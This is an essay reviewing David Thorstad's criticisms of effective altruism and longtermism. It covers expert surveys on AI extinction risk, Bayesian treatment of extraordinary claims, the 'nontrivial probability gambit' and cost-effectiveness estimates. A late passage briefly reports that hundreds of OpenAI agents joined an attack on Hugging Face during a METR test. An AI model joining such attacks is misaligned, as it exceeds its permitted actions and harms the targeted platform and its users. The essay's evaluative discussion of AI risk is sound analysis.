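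Two later posts concern how people argue in these venues. One is about decoupling, or judging a claim apart from its context. Brown (2022), in *Decoupling, Contextualising and Rationality*, introduces the idea with a tweet in which Richard Dawkins said that eugenics would work in practice, whatever anyone thought of its morality. Some readers took this as a claim about biology, while others thought nobody could responsibly say it without addressing what it suggests. *Decoupling vs Contextualizing Norms* quotes the blogger John Nerst, who wrote that decouplers seem to the other side to lack empathy, while the other side seems to decouplers to be biased and unable to think straight. Thorstad's distinction between two types of decoupling is sensible because scholars need some decoupling, as in anonymous review, which deliberately separates an argument from its author.

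Thorstad's post on ironically authentic speech is about irony that lets writers deny they meant what they said. A referee can deal with this better than a commenter can, because a referee can ask the author to say plainly whether they assert the claim, and an editor can hold the paper back until they do. Thorstad's charge is hard to prove because a reader has to guess what the writer believes, and sometimes the writer really is joking.

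### What do outside experts think about AI risk?

In June 2023 Thorstad described the claim that AI has a sizable chance of soon killing everyone as an idiosyncratic view that makes scholars distrust the movement. That description was already doubtful, because less than four weeks earlier Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other AI scientists had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority.

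The research group AI Impacts, which has ties to the movement, surveyed 2,778 AI researchers later that year. Depending on how it worded the question, between 38% and 51% of them gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as human extinction. Only about 15% of the people it invited took part, and worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. But the view would be idiosyncratic only if the people who didn't answer thought very differently from those who did.

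Thorstad's claim is easier to defend because it says "soon", while the main questions set no near deadline. The typical answer was also around 5%, closer to Garfinkel's estimate than to Yudkowsky's. And expertise in building AI doesn't make researchers experts in the arguments about extinction. Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 78% thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, but only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would seek some of the same things, such as resources. A referee from that group might know less about the argument than the author.

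ConcernedEAs predicted that an intergovernmental panel on AI, working by consensus, would take a much less extreme position than most prominent effective altruists. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs and more than 100 experts help to write, is the nearest thing to such a panel. Its second edition, from February 2026, treats loss of control over AI as a serious subject on which experts disagree. It says that the systems of the time lacked the abilities to cause it but were improving in relevant ways. So ConcernedEAs have been right so far, and Thorstad's description "idiosyncratic" no longer fits.

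### Does the movement answer academic criticism?

Individual effective altruists reply to Thorstad's criticisms, but the movement's big organisations mostly haven't. In *Is There Actually a Standard or Convincing Response to David Thorstad's Criticisms* (May 2025), Mathers asked Forum users whether any leading organisation or longtermist had replied to Thorstad's papers, some of which argue that longtermists overestimate how many people the future will hold. He admired the Global Priorities Institute for employing such a harsh critic of longtermism, but saw little point in asking for criticism and then ignoring it.

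The economist who posts as trammell, and who wrote the essay on deferring to insiders, gave an answer that got 148 points. As far as he could see, others had refuted every important argument in Thorstad's papers against longtermism before Thorstad made it. He thought readers who knew the earlier work saw nothing new and moved on, while newcomers assumed nobody had an answer.

His example was *The Scope of Longtermism*, in which Thorstad argues that the best option is seldom the one with the largest long-term benefits. Thorstad gives three reasons: the effects of most actions fade quickly, their distant good and bad effects are hard to predict and tend to cancel out, and we may not know which actions would have large lasting effects. Trammell replied with an earlier paper by Hilary Greaves and MacAskill, who argue that a donation to asteroid monitoring does more than twice as much good in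 the long run as a donation to GiveWell's top charity does in the short run. If so, anyone with a dollar to give has a better long-term option, however rare such options are.

Another commenter, titotal, pointed out that Thorstad accepts the asteroid case and calls it special. Trammell said this misses the point, because a donor can choose asteroids in every decision about where to give. Karthik Tadepalli then asked why longtermists don't give to asteroid monitoring, and complained that they were defending AI work with a case that looks very different. Trammell answered that he was defending neither AI work nor longtermism, only the claim that Greaves and MacAskill had already answered Thorstad's paper.

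Trammell has a good point that Thorstad needs to explain why a donor today can't do what Congress did when it funded an asteroid survey, which Thorstad agrees was worthwhile. A commenter, David T, suggested that asteroid monitoring may already have enough money, and that a high near-term risk from AI would make protection against asteroids worth much less. Trammell called both explanations perfectly reasonable, but said that Thorstad's paper contains neither. But this falls far short of showing that all of Thorstad's important arguments failed from the start, and trammell argued the case in detail for only one paper.

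The exchange is also a small test of peer review, because a journal had published *The Scope of Longtermism* and Forum users gave trammell's criticism of it 148 points. If he is right, the journal's referees accepted a paper that cites its strongest opponent without answering the main argument; otherwise, Forum users upvoted a mistaken criticism.

Others have replied to Thorstad at length. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks* argues that even if humanity is eventually doomed, there could be immense value before the end. *Extinction risk and longtermism* calls his papers very much worth reading but judges that the argument fails. Its writer had criticised his reasoning about space settlement a week earlier. Thorstad's general answer is that longtermists tell him their case can survive each objection separately, but never check whether it can survive all of them together.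 Leah Pierson posted this answer in the Mathers thread, from a podcast she had recorded with him.

Nobody in the thread could point to an official reply from 80,000 Hours or Open Philanthropy. JWS, another commenter, said that longtermism had lost momentum, and blamed hostile reactions from intellectuals in 2022 followed by the collapse of FTX. Trammell partly conceded the point about the lack of replies. He wrote that by the time it became clear that Thorstad's papers deserved a direct response, the few people who could have given one had mostly moved on, mainly because AI was progressing faster than they had expected and they thought philosophy about AI had become more valuable. He added that he had emailed Thorstad in November with an objection to another paper and followed up in February, and that Thorstad had said he was too busy to consider it.

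## How much evidence do extraordinary claims need?

Extraordinary claims need enough evidence to outweigh how unlikely they initially were. Thorstad and his critics could nearly all accept that, but they disagree about how unlikely effective altruism's claims were. Since 2023, one claim he called extraordinary, that AI would advance very fast, has largely come true.

In Part 6 of *Epistemics*, Thorstad adopts the astronomer Carl Sagan's principle that extraordinary claims require extraordinary evidence. It isn't enough to show that such a claim is physically possible, or that a few considerations point towards it. He has three claims in mind: existential risk pessimism, the time of perils hypothesis (that existential risk is high now but may soon fall by orders of magnitude and stay low), and ambitious growth expectations for AI and world output.

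Bayes' rule makes the principle exact:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds before the evidence is considered. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose a claim starts with a probability of 1 in 1,000, or odds of 1 to 999, and the evidence has a likelihood ratio of 20. Multiplying the two gives odds of 20 to 999, which is a probability of about 2%. Reaching 50% would take a likelihood ratio of 999.

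No single piece of evidence has to be that strong. Three independent pieces with a ratio of 20 each have a combined ratio of 8,000, which raises the probability of the same claim to about 89%. Three blog posts that repeat one argument can't be combined this way, because they aren't independent.

### What makes a claim extraordinary?

All of this depends on the prior, and Sagan's saying gives no way to choose one. Deming (2016) complains in *Do Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence?* that Sagan never defined "extraordinary", so people use the saying against anything outside the mainstream. He draws on David Hume's essay on miracles. If people have watched lead fall a million times, a hundred thousand reports of floating lead aren't enough to show that it floats. On this account, a claim is extraordinary only when a huge number of observations contradict that specific claim, not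 just because it is new or unpopular.

Deming takes this too far when he says that a cold fusion experiment counts as untested if even one condition differs from those in earlier failed experiments. By that rule, the claim that a perpetual motion machine works would be ordinary whenever its design was new.

Arbital's *Extraordinary claims* has a better test. (Yudkowsky helped to create Arbital, a reference site, so it is not a neutral source.) A claim is extraordinary if it contains a lot of detail that nothing yet supports, or if it breaks a deep generalisation about how the world works. It doesn't matter how extreme the consequences would be or how many people believe the claim. For example, global warming was an ordinary claim even before anyone had checked the temperature record, however alarming it sounded, because carbon dioxide was known to trap heat and the laws of physics don't rule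 out a result just because humans would find it expensive.

Part 6 does badly on this point because Thorstad introduces his three targets as claims that "most observers regard as extraordinary", which is close to judging claims by how many people find them extraordinary. But Arbital's test doesn't settle the matter in the movement's favor either. "AI might kill everyone" is alarming but not very detailed, while the time of perils hypothesis specifies when risk falls, how far, and how long it stays low, and each of those details needs support.

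### UFOs and the Bank of Japan

Thorstad illustrates the principle with two other claims. One is from Robin Hanson, the economist who once shared the blog Overcoming Bias with Yudkowsky. Hanson counts more than 100,000 reported UFO sightings since 1940, and guesses that at least a thousand are both hard to explain and show abilities far beyond any known technology. He considers four explanations: mistakes, lies and hoaxes, secret groups on Earth, and secret groups from elsewhere. He rejects hoaxes because they would require a huge conspiracy lasting many decades. He rejects mistakes because most would have to involve something closer to gross incompetence than a slip, and he suggests that readers who can't see this should pay more attention. He therefore puts substantial weight on the two explanations involving secret groups.

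Thorstad can find no argument from Hanson against the possibility that the reports are mistakes, which is how most people explain sightings of ghosts and Bigfoot. Hanson says only that the evidence for ghosts looks much worse to him. Thorstad is right, and the proportion of baffling reports further weakens Hanson's case. If ordinary error makes 1% of reports baffling, we should expect about a thousand baffling reports out of 100,000 even without aliens.

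The other claim is Yudkowsky's. In his book *Inadequate Equilibria* he says that the Bank of Japan's tight monetary policy before 2013 cost the country trillions of dollars, and that he could tell this from reading economics blogs, particularly Scott Sumner's. He uses the case to attack what he calls modest epistemology, the modesty about one's own reasoning that Thorstad defends. He argues partly that the bank's officials lost little by being wrong and no outsider could make money by correcting them, so their seniority was weak evidence that they were right. He was also choosing between economists who disagreed, rather than opposing all of them.

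As proof, Yudkowsky says real output had been falling, and that it grew by 2.3% once a new governor, Haruhiko Kuroda, began printing money. Matthew Barnett checked this against official data in a post on LessWrong. Output had not been falling before 2013, except during the global recession. It grew by about 2.0% that year, and Barnett could see no change in the trend after Kuroda arrived. Unemployment fell, but it had already been falling at about the same rate. Sumner himself thought the bank's new policy did raise output, but called "trillions of dollars" excessive.

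So Yudkowsky's evidence was poor, but his claim was less wild than it sounds. Japan produced between $5 trillion and $6 trillion a year, so a shortfall of 2% for 20 years would come to a little over $2 trillion. The expert he relied on also agreed with him about the direction of the effect. Thorstad says that even the friendliest experts "publicly condemned" Yudkowsky's claims as extreme, which is a strong description of Sumner's remark. Yudkowsky rejects the programmer Hal Finney's version of the principle that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, in which the majority view determines what counts as extraordinary. Thorstad says he rejects the principle itself.

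Thorstad's two chosen cases can't support a charge against a whole movement. He doesn't show that effective altruists came to believe in alien visitors or changed their minds about Japanese monetary policy, and the correction he relies on came from a user of the forum Yudkowsky founded. The cases do show that two admired writers can be very confident on weak evidence, which is a reason to check their other claims. Thorstad ends by asking whether the evidence for his three targets is any better, a good question that he doesn't try to answer in Part 6.

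### Is a small probability enough?

Some longtermists reply that their claims don't need to be likely. Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher who often defends effective altruism, argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025) that even a 1% chance of extremely high stakes makes the stakes high in expectation, whatever the other 99% looks like, unless an equally large bad possibility cancels it. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog, in *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, starts from an estimate that the future could hold 10⁵² happy people. If that estimate has a 0.01% chance of being right, the expected number is 10⁴⁸, and lowering the risk of extinction by one part in 10²⁰ still adds 10²⁸ lives in expectation.

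The arithmetic is correct, but the result depends on the probability. Suppose a project adds 10¹² future lives if some doubtful claim is true, and none otherwise. If the claim has a 1% probability of being true, the project adds 10¹⁰ lives in expectation, which is more than the number of people now alive, but if the probability is 10⁻¹⁰, it adds 100.

In his papers, Thorstad explains why the value of reducing extinction risk depends so much on the time of perils, the claim that the risk is high now but will soon fall. Suppose every century is worth the same amount and carries a 20% risk of extinction. Humanity can then expect four more centuries, or five if someone removes all of this century's risk. The gain is one century whatever the level of risk, because the later dangers remain. Now suppose that risk drops to 1 in 100,000 per century after this century. Removing this century's risk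 then gains about 20,000 centuries. So a 1% chance of that drop adds about 200 centuries to the expected gain, and a 1 in 20,000 chance adds about one.

In Part 10 of *Epistemics*, Thorstad calls the longtermists' reply the nontrivial probability gambit. They defend a doubtful claim by giving it a small but useful probability, without offering new evidence. He objects that anyone could defend any claim this way, such as a future "time of carols" in which everyone is tied up and forced to listen to Christmas carols for ever. He thinks it sensible to call this absurdly unlikely, and would put its probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰. He thinks strong claims about the far future should start out with trivial probabilities, because they have countless rivals and most of these claims must be false.

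Thorstad then breaks the time of perils hypothesis into parts. In the versions that give the largest values, risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, falls within a few centuries, falls by four or five orders of magnitude, and stays low for a million or a billion years. If each part had a 1 in 10 chance given the parts before it, the hypothesis would have a 1 in 10,000 chance. For the hypothesis to have a chance of only 10⁻¹⁰, each part would need a chance of roughly 1 in 300. Thorstad says it isn't obvious that the hypothesis deserves a probability of 1%, or even 10⁻¹⁵, but he doesn't argue for a figure of his own.

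Each use of the gambit also shrinks the expected value further. Longtermists use it for the size of the future population, the time of perils, and fanaticism about tiny chances. Six appeals to a 1% chance reduce 10¹² lives to one in expectation. Thorstad calls this strategy "shedding zeroes" and is writing a book, *Beyond Longtermism*, based on it. The strategy works much less well against Bentham's Bulldog, whose starting figure has 52 zeroes, so removing them all would take 26 such appeals.

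Bentham's Bulldog also argued that the zeroes cancel only if the probability of a huge future falls as fast as its value rises, and that anyone unsure whether it does should give some weight to models in which it doesn't. He holds that the expected value is infinite if there is any chance of creating infinitely many happy minds. A commenter pointed out that every other action also leaves some chance of infinite value, so the argument can't be used to rank saving the world above making a sandwich.

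Chappell replied that Part 10 misrepresents him. He said he was objecting to a paper in which Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false" and treated that as a problem for longtermism, when what matters is whether its probability is negligible. He said he was not trying to persuade anyone that the probability is 1%. He seems right that he was misrepresented, since his post says outright that people may give such claims a vanishingly low probability if they sincerely think it warranted. He also seems right that the time of carols is far less credible than the time of perils, because nobody is working towards the carols, while most people would like humanity to survive and some will work for it.

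Vasco Grilo, another commenter, asked Chappell where such probabilities come from. Grilo imagined asking seven-year-olds whether gravity weakens with the 2nd, 20th or 200th power of distance. If 60% chose the right answer and the rest split evenly between the other two, the average would be a power of about 45. Grilo argued that assigning weights without evidence produces nonsense like this, and that even a small, seemingly "reasonable" weight on an extreme model can outweigh everything else. Chappell answered that he dismisses Pascal's mugger (a stranger who promises astronomical rewards for your wallet) in much the same way, but finds the stakes of existential risk far more credible.

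The remaining disagreement is about one probability, and Thorstad prefers not to give his estimate. He explained that he would rather call the arguments "inconclusive" and let readers decide how badly they fail, because readers start from very different priors and most academics already find the claims implausible. This is reasonable in a journal article, but to judge whether the gambit works, a reader has to know whether the probability is nearer 1 in 100 or 1 in a billion. One commenter on Part 10 said he would probably side with Chappell if Thorstad's figure is below about 1 in 10,000.

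### What happened to cost-effectiveness analysis?

People who run a cost-effectiveness analysis have to write such numbers down. In Parts 4 and 5, from the summer of 2023, Thorstad points out that effective altruists used to insist on this. Some dismissed political action because nobody had produced a detailed estimate of what it achieved per dollar. Some of the same people now support longtermist projects that have no such estimate, or only a sketchy one. Thorstad asks whether they found new arguments or gave old ones more weight, and says that if they can't explain the change, critics may suspect it had social causes.

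smountjoy, a Forum user who had made exactly this switch, replied that the best explanation in their own case was that they had reconsidered the arguments. But smountjoy agreed that the whole thing "smells like motivated reasoning". They also remembered a different account from Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded GiveWell and Open Philanthropy: he began with a narrow focus because that was practical at the time, and widened it as he learned more.

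One commenter thought that estimates were nearly useless in both politics and longtermism, but that mistakes did less harm in longtermism. They gave the example of a misjudged pandemic plan, which might accidentally wipe out ordinary flu. Another commenter replied that AI safety work can speed up dangerous AI, and that drawing attention to biological risks can spread dangerous information. The second commenter is right, and people who might do harm by accident have more reason to estimate their effects.

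The movement still follows the practice for work that helps people now. Open Philanthropy's *GiveWell's Top Charities Are (Increasingly) Hard to Beat* describes how the foundation compared such grants with giving cash to people in extreme poverty, and later with GiveWell's charities.

A similar rough calculation is possible for AI, with explicit inputs that readers can dispute individually. In a passage that Thorstad quotes in Part 10, Greaves and MacAskill suggest that $1 billion of well-aimed spending has at least a 1 in 100,000 chance of averting an existential catastrophe from AI. If that catastrophe would kill 8 billion people, the spending saves 80,000 lives in expectation, at $12,500 each. Thorstad's figure for the best charities was about $5,000 per life. At Greaves and MacAskill's lower bound, AI safety is therefore less cost-effective than those charities unless future people count.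 If the chance is above about 1 in 40,000, AI safety is more cost-effective even counting only present lives, without assuming a time of perils.

### How have the three claims fared since 2023?

**Growth in AI and world output.** Recent results strongly support the expectation of rapid AI progress. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its FrontierMath benchmark in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%. In *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (September 2026), QbitAI reported a score of 97.6% on a revised version. In *Research acceleration* (November 2026), OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March.

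Under Arbital's test, expecting fast progress was not extraordinary even in 2023. Researchers had already measured how models improved with more data and computing power, and people who forecast fast progress were mostly extending that pattern. In a 2024 paper, *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, Thorstad argued that AI systems were unlikely to quickly improve themselves far beyond human intelligence. Predicting such self-improvement is a stronger claim than predicting fast progress. These figures don't settle whether it will happen, but they make it harder to call the underlying growth assumptions implausible.

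Tom Davidson's forecast for world output still lacks the kind of support that the AI forecasts now have. In a 2021 report for Open Philanthropy, he thought it plausible that output would at some point this century grow by more than 30% a year, which would double it in under three years. From 2023 to 2025 it grew by a little over 3% a year, an ordinary rate. Faster work doesn't lead directly to more output. *AI boosts worker productivity* (MIT Sloan, September 2026) described research in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. But Davidson's forecast was about what happens once AI can replace most human labour, so three normal years aren't much evidence against it.

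Humanity's survival since 2023 is almost no evidence against existential risk pessimism. Even if the risk is one in six per century, as Ord estimates, the chance of getting through three years is about 99.5%. Estimates of the risk from AI alone still vary widely. A commenter on *Bentham's Bulldog is wrong about AI risk* compared 10% from Ord, 2.6% from Bentham's Bulldog and less than 1% from expert forecasters. The forecasters' figure now deserves a little less trust, because in a 2022 tournament the best of them gave AI only about a 2% chance of winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did.

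Evidence about how AI systems misbehave has improved. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August 2026 that about 700 of OpenAI's agents had joined an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during a test. In October, in a review of Anthropic's risk report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from that company's models was probably low as of July, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough, and capability has been growing fast. This evidence should raise anyone's estimate of extinction risk somewhat, but a break-in is far less serious than extinction and doesn't support an estimate of 10% over one of 2%.

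Thorstad's position has changed little. In Part 10 he still lists the claim that AI or biological threats pose a significant near-term risk among those that lack evidence, although he no longer lists growth in AI and world output. He has said in a Forum comment about biological risk that he has a very hard time getting anyone even to tell him what they are worried about.

**The time of perils.** This hypothesis is about the coming centuries, so nothing since 2023 could have tested it, and the case for it rests on argument. Mathers gives one of the few numerical arguments. Once humanity has spread to about 60 star systems, he estimates at least a 25% chance that existential risk falls below 1 in 100,000 per century, because most dangers threaten a single planet and nothing can travel faster than light. If humanity has even a 1% chance of getting that far, the probability of the hypothesis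 is about 1 in 400. That is far above the 1 in 20,000 at which it stopped mattering in the simple model, so Thorstad would need to show that one of these numbers is much too high.

Astronomical stakes need either a steep fall in risk or a future in which each century is worth far more than the last. A commenter on *Rule high stakes in, not out* first objected that a long future requires absurdly low risk in later centuries. He withdrew the objection when he realised that the expected length of the future is still infinite if the risk in the Nth century is only about 1/N. However, that expected length grows extremely slowly with the number of centuries counted. If risk is 1 in 5 this century, 1 in 6 in the next, 1 in 7 after that, and so on for a billion years, humanity can expect just under 60 more centuries, and removing this century's risk adds about 15.

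Settling other star systems might bring both. But Mathers makes an exception for AI, the danger that worries longtermists most, because a hostile AI could follow people from one system to the next.
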